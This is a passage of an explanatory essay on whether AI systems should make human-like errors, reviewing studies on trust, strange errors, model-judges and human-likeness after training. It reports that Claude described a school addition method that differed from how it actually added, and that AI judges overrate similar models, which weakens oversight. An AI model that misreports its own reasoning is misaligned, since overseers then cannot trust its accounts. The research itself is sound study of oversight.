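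Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. But errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who seldom read or watched anything about AI bid less when all five errors were on easy diagrams.

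Participants who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on the hard ones, which may have offset some of the damage. Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation. The pattern was equally easy to spot in both groups, and people may mind odd errors less when they can predict where they will occur. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do.

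The clearest evidence that oddness itself reduces trust comes from a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They took real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and paired answers that parents had rated as equally useless, one a more reasonable mistake than the other. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. About 450 parents saw the reasonable mistakes, and about 450 others saw the unreasonable ones.

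| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey over one to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey after the experiment | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Parents' trust in Dewey fell 75% further after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones.

### Whether the lost trust is deserved

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, Dewey, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in quality. In an interview on the podcast Colloquy, Raux said that 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful. The extra distrust was an overreaction as a judgment of how often Dewey is right.

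But the baby-food answer does show a real difference between Dewey and people. Instead of writing its answers, the chatbot picks them from a stock that people have checked, using a score for how similar two texts are. This score is related to what people mean by similarity, but it isn't the same. Dewey recommended baby food to someone who needed a car seat, which shows that two things can score as similar even when people consider them far apart. A more reasonable mistake would have made this difference harder to see. The parents were reacting to the difference, but they treated it as evidence about accuracy.

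No participants in these experiments were asked what they thought the system was responding to, so the results support premise 4 only in part. They show that odd errors make people warier, which offers some protection against a system that works in an unfamiliar way, but not that people come to understand the difference.

People may need the warning because they tend to assume AI is like them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

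Presenting an AI as human-like seems to strengthen this assumption. Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and see whether each answer was right. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Some participants were shown the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and others were shown it as a "black box".

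At the end, 34% of those who had worked with Morgan chose the AI for everything, and 55% chose the best policy. Among those who had used the black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. These results come from 117 people. An earlier and larger sample showed the same difference in how many chose the AI for everything, but the black-box group was no more likely to find the best policy, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. The groups differed only in how the AI was presented, so the experiment doesn't show what effect human-like errors would have. If such errors also encourage people to assume that an AI has the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, human-like training could falsely reassure them as well as remove a warning.

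### The case for human-like errors

Schneier and Sanders give the best reason to want human-like errors anyway, which is that society already knows how to catch them. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams mark the limb before operating and count the instruments afterwards, and accountants enter every sum twice. These checks work because human mistakes follow patterns. People tend to err at the edges of what they know, their mistakes come in clusters, and they often realise when they don't know enough. By contrast, Schneier and Sanders write that a language model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats, and that it will sound just as confident either way.

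They see two directions for research. One is to make models err more like people, so that existing checks work on them. The other is to build new checks for the errors models already make. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a human expert would not put up with. The second would leave the odd errors available as evidence. But a commenter on their essay pointed out that each generation of models makes different mistakes, so a check designed for one may not suit the next.

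Making a model's mistakes more human-like is harder than it sounds, because the look of a wrong answer is only part of what makes human mistakes manageable. A doctor who misreads one unusual scan will probably hesitate over the next, and colleagues can use that hesitation. The penalty on unintelligible mistakes that Schneier and Sanders suggest makes each wrong answer more plausible, but it doesn't make the mistakes cluster or teach the model to admit ignorance. A model could therefore make errors that look human without giving the signs people use to catch them.

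Philosophers have encountered a similar problem in asking what makes a machine's answer worth believing. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people either can't notice or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. The definition includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks, but it is narrower than that of a non-human error, which needn't be radically wrong.

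Rathkopf and Heinrichs use an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man named Roger sorts photographs of cubes from photographs of other things and is almost always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks this should shake our confidence in Roger's other answers about cubes, despite his good record. Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply this to an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgments right and an AI that gets 990 right. If only the error rate matters, people should believe the AI whenever the two disagree. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that an error rate is enough for judging a person only because we already know roughly what human mistakes are like, and we don't know this about the AI's mistakes.

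One remedy would be to limit how strange a system's errors can be. If experts could use their own sense of similarity to measure how far any answer is from the truth, regulators could allow only systems whose answers are never off by more than a set distance $\delta$. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two problems. Nobody can test every input, so testing could show only that no answer has been off by more than $\delta$ so far. The limit would also probably exclude some systems whose errors are strange but which are more accurate overall. In their example, choosing the oncologist over the AI would mean 50 errors in 1,000 instead of 10.

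Another problem is that the limit applies only to answers, so a network could satisfy it and still base them on features that people don't use. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, warn more generally that safer outputs don't show where a system's behaviour comes from.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that people will have to live with strange errors until somebody develops a theory of which patterns in the input cause them. *The strangest error*, a reply to their paper, doubts that such a theory is possible. It argues that these errors come from the gaps that any generalisation from examples leaves, so removing one error allows another to appear. If that is right, training can change which strange errors a system makes but can't be relied on to end them.

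### When the checker has the same blind spots

Existing checks also depend on the checker noticing the system's errors. People usually miss mistakes they would have made themselves, so the more human-like a system's errors are, the more of them a human checker is likely to miss.

The best evidence comes from AI systems that check one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA. It modifies error consistency so that two models agree on a question only to the extent that they favour the same answer. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$, their observed agreement is the average over all questions of

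$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

For questions with $n$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. CAPA combines observed and expected agreement by the same formula as error consistency.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with complete certainty. Their expected agreement is 0.653. If they miss the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answers, CAPA is 1. If they miss the same 20 but always choose different wrong answers, CAPA is about 0.42, although error consistency is still 1. If they never miss the same question, CAPA is about −0.15.

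Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to several thousand difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, similarity and marks still had correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model of the same family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

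Higher marks at the same accuracy mean that a judge either accepted more wrong answers or rejected fewer right ones, and we can't tell which from the overall marks. But shared blind spots would lead a judge to accept more wrong answers. The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so using one model to check another may become less effective as models improve.

Human checkers might do better than these results suggest, since they can consult colleagues, records and instruments that the system didn't use. They could also do worse, if training makes the system's mistakes resemble the ones they tend to make. Either way, the results are a reason to value a checker who differs from the system, and human-like training reduces that difference.

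### A medical image reader

A hospital choosing between two AI systems for reading scans could face both kinds of loss. In this invented example, a radiologist working alone would misread 60 of 1,000 scans. The first system misreads 50, but its errors are bizarre, such as reporting a broken ankle on a chest scan, and a radiologist who checks its answers catches 90% of the errors. The second, after human-like training, misreads only 30, but its errors are plausible, such as mistaking a small tumour for a blood vessel, and the radiologist catches 20%. The table shows how many wrong readings remain if the radiologist never overrules a correct reading.

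| | Bizarre errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist checks every reading | 5 | 24 |
| Nobody checks | 50 | 30 |
| The hospital abandons the system | 60 | 60 |

When a radiologist checks the readings, the first system gives much better results, even though it is less accurate. To match it, the second system would have to misread no more than 6 scans in 1,000. If nobody checks, the second system is better, because errors that are easy to spot are caught only if someone looks. The first system's advantage also disappears if its errors alarm the staff so much that they stop using it, as some parents did with Dewey. The hospital would then have 60 wrong readings instead of 5.

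The example may make bizarre errors seem easier to catch than they are. Anyone can see that a panda isn't a gibbon, but people can recognise an error as radically wrong only if they know the truth, and the person checking may not. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a system that reports meningitis when a patient has a brain tumour. The patient couldn't tell that the report was absurd.

Counting uncaught errors leaves out the loss that premise 4 describes. Suppose both systems rely partly on a faint pattern that the hospital's scanner leaves in its images. The first system's bizarre errors give staff a reason to ask what it is responding to, and perhaps to test it before they buy a new scanner. The second system's errors look like a colleague's, so staff may expect it to cope with the new scanner as a colleague would. Once the scanner is replaced, the system could start failing on scans that the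 radiologist finds easy.

Staff could get the same warning in other ways, such as by testing each system on scans from several other machines. The system's developer could also test it with metamers or controversial stimuli. But making metamers requires access to the network's activations, and a hospital that buys a finished product may see only its answers. Premise 4 is therefore least plausible for developers who have and use this access, and most plausible for people who must decide whether to trust a particular reading.

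## Whether the argument carries over to language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. It first learns to do this in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct.

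An image classifier has no particular reason to behave like a person at first, though engineers may later train it to be more human-like. A language model gets a kind of human-like training from the start, because pretraining rewards it for matching what people write, including their mistakes. Much of its divergence from people could therefore be hidden before anyone asks it a question.

### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

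In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted some of the odd errors that would remain. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet.

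The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

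Text encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times more common on the internet than text shifted 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person working through the alphabet might get a few letters wrong, but would be very unlikely to produce a different fluent sentence.

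Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen. For a coded message $x$ and a possible answer $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Suppose (with invented figures) that, given the model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher, the message fits the right sentence 10 times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as likely as the right one to appear in ordinary text, the model will still favour it by 10 to 1. A preference for likely text helps with most other tasks, such as interpreting a misspelled question. These errors are therefore some evidence of how the model normally gets things right, as were the altered pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used to train a new network to recognise real animals.

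A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned to work through problems in writing before answering. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, but the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

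But o1-preview used far more text to work out the second-letter acronyms. This looks like the case in premise 3, where the errors are gone but a trace of their cause remains. The extra work is only weak evidence of divergence, because people would probably also take longer over second letters. The cipher results are harder to explain by what people find difficult. When the answers were unlikely text, o1-preview also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, although both need the same steps.

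*Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 automatically generated prompts that spelled out a strategy. Accuracy improved most on the less common shifts, though GPT-4o's accuracy fell.

### Odd errors in newer models

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. When asked for an answer with no working, GPT-5.2 gave the number of 1s in 11000 as odd. It also gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

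Only the first of these is clearly non-human. Nobody who can see 11000 and knows what "odd" means would get it wrong, whereas being out by exactly 100 is a typical slip in mental arithmetic. A language model receives text in tokens, chunks that can cover several characters, so it may not get the five digits separately. But the tokens count as part of the model if the eye counts as part of the person.

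In a family of smaller models, Qwen2.5, Sato also measured how strongly accuracy on multiplication correlated with how often the numbers appeared in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which Sato takes as a shift from memorising answers to calculating them. The largest models' mistakes also looked more like a person's, although nobody had trained them to make human mistakes.

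Memory still causes odd errors elsewhere. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if the horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

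| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over both versions of the riddles, models and people were about equally accurate, at 68% and 66%. But 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

The researchers also tested whether each model had memorised the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each one and checking whether it could complete the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Memorisation produced both the right answers and the wrong ones, which makes these errors good evidence for premise 1.

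People make some of these errors too, however. They looked for a trick in 12% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 50% for the models. The models answered without extended reasoning, while people had unlimited time. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the trick had been removed, so not all language models have this weakness.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on more everyday questions about cause and effect. The people got 71% right. The questions they found hard tended to be hard for the models too, even after the researchers controlled for how common the wording was. If the same pattern-matching causes both sets of errors, as the title suggests, a human-like error may sometimes mean that the model works in a human-like way.

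### How Claude adds two numbers

A human-like answer can also come from an unfamiliar method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, identified which parts influenced the answer, and checked their account by suppressing or changing those parts in the original model.

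The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

According to the researchers, Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It had to find its own way of doing sums during training, while its explanations imitate the ones people write. Anyone who judged it by its answer and explanation would conclude that it adds the way people say they do.

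This also makes Sato's multiplication errors harder to interpret. An answer that is off by 100 but has the correct last two digits looks like the result of a missed carry. But a model that worked out the answer's approximate size and its last digits separately could make the same mistake if its estimate of the size was slightly off. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 multiplies this way, but because it might, a human-looking error doesn't prove that the model used a human method.

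In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière warn against treating a method as incompetent just because people don't use it. The argument about non-human errors doesn't need that assumption, since two equally good methods can fail in different circumstances. People also use shortcuts such as rough estimates when they add in their heads, so Claude's method may be less alien than it first appears. The study looked at one finished model, so it can't show whether training had removed errors that would once have revealed the method.

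### Exams made for people

Most people judge a language model by what it gets right, often on exams written for humans. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that these exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

An exam can test a student with a few questions because people's misunderstandings are limited and consistent. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question will expose it. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

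$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

Anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, if their interpretation is one a person might have. A model's interpretation may fall outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of such interpretations, so the model could pass and still be wrong about almost anything else. The researchers call this failure a potemkin. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same metaphor of a false village for image classifiers eleven years earlier.

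"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

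In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, but the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini. Where the rate is high, the errors may come from conflicting criteria for writing and judging examples rather than from a stable non-human concept.

The argument is weakest in its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that a person who understood the concept wouldn't fail these tasks, but they support this with selected examples, not human scores. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel, so some of the models' failures are probably errors that people make too. Defining a concept may also be too easy a test of understanding, though models that also had to answer several yes-or-no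 questions correctly did only modestly better on the later tasks.

Human-like training would make these exams valid for a model if the model could then misunderstand things in the same ways people can. But training on the exams may only teach it to avoid the failures examiners have noticed.

### Post-training is not always human-like training

Several studies from 2026 found that training a model on human preferences makes it less like a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave about 26 million responses. They scored each model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual response, so a lower score means a better match.

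Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to handle images. But among the Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

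Post-training tends to make a model put more probability on its most likely answer, which could worsen the score even if that answer stays the same. Binz and colleagues found that the most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show why preference training can have this effect. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ measure how much people like the answer. The usual training objective has the solution

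$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In an invented example, half of people answer a question briefly and half answer at length, and the starting model does the same. If readers prefer the long answers by 1 unit and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of long answers by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model then gives a long answer 88% of the time. People like it better, but it no longer answers as they do.

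The same training could move a starting model closer to people if it gave too few long answers. It would match them exactly only if the preferences corrected the model's exact errors, and Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign of such a correction in three collections of real preferences.

They then trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving popular answers more weight made the models better at predicting votes but worse at predicting unseen human answers than models trained with equal weights. So did favouring unpopular answers and, in all 40 runs, assigning the same unequal weights at random. Training directly on human answers with equal weights made the models more human-like. Before this training, a classifier could tell their answers from people's almost perfectly. Afterwards it was much less accurate,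 even on questions from a different forum.

The effect of post-training also depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting how people bargain, negotiate and respond to persuasion over several rounds. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. In one-round games, however, the post-trained model did better about four times as often as the base model, and post-trained models also did better on simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do in theory, which helps when people roughly follow the theory but not when they retaliate or bear a grudge.

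Pretraining doesn't always make models more human-like either. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), as models got better at predicting the next word, they at first matched people's reading times better, but beyond a certain point the match got worse. Models past that point may easily predict words that people find harder to predict.

### Centaur and its critics

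Centaur is a clearer example of human-like training. Marcel Binz and others started with the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it to predict more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical paper, accepts that Centaur predicts people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

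Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's improvement in predicting people carried over to experiments outside its training set, with an average effect size of 0.28, which is larger than the typical loss from post-training. Binz's *Centaur* (2024), an early version of the paper, also reports that the training made the model's internal activity more similar to human brain activity, which is evidence that it changed the model's representations as well as its answers.

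But Centaur can behave very differently from people when the task changes. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. These figures come from a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). A person has to hold the digits in memory, but a language model still has the whole list in its input, and learning to predict choices doesn't change that.

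*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. On four tasks, the researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. On all four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models did. When the researchers removed everything except the sequence of earlier choices, it still did better on two.

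The false instruction is a less convincing test than it sounds, because the transcripts still contained the choices of people who had done the original task and hadn't pressed J every time. A good forecaster would notice that the participant was ignoring the instruction and would ignore it too. The test with only the choices is more revealing, because it shows how well Centaur can predict choices without information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Still, Centaur did better with the original instructions on every task, so these patterns don't explain all of its performance.

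Musslick (2025) points out that predicting each of a person's choices in turn is easier than behaving like a person. For each prediction, the model is given the person's real choices up to that point, which keep its predictions close to the person's behaviour. When Centaur has to produce a whole series of choices on its own, its behaviour departs systematically from people's.

Centaur resembles the robust image networks that agree with people on ordinary photographs and disagree on controversial ones. Its training rewarded it for predicting the next choice in familiar kinds of experiment, and tests of other behaviour exposed differences from people. This only partly supports premise 3, because the critics mostly tested the finished model. To show that the training reduced errors more than divergence, they would have to run the same tests of memory and independent behaviour on the original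 Llama.

### Where the comparison with vision holds and where it fails

In both fields, differences from people can remain when the answers are right. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three recent models 100 puzzles that each had between three and eight correct solutions, such as mazes with several equally short routes. For a puzzle with $n$ solutions, where solvers choose solution $i$ with probability $p_i$, they measured variety by

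$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n},$$

which is 0 if everyone chooses the same solution and 1 if all solutions are equally popular. People averaged 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 0.48, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.29. Telling the models to answer like a person didn't consistently bring them closer, and neither did more reasoning.

The lower variety is partly expected, because the researchers compared many different people with repeated answers from one model. One person solving the same maze 100 times might also keep choosing one route. But the models also favoured solutions that differed from people's and were more alike from model to model.

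Unlike a test based on metamers, this one needs only a model's answers, so a customer without access to the model's activations could use it. That weakens premise 4 for language models, at least on tasks with several right answers. People who look only for mistakes would miss the difference, and they already tend to expect a model's abilities to resemble their own.

The comparison with vision is weaker for the causes of the errors. People can't see the change that makes an image network label a panda as a gibbon, but they can read every word of a cipher or a riddle. The language model differs from them in how much weight it gives to a familiar phrase or a likely sentence. This often makes its odd errors easier to interpret than an image network's. McCoy and colleagues predicted the errors in their study from how the models had learned, before running the tests.

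The other difference concerns premise 2. Image researchers have reduced non-human errors partly by training networks to use the cues people use. In language models, odd errors seem to have become rarer more because training made the models better at the task. Training to reason helped o1-preview with rare tasks that earlier models failed, but it made behaviour less human-like in the models that Binz and colleagues compared. If both effects occur in the same model, it could make fewer odd errors while behaving less like people.
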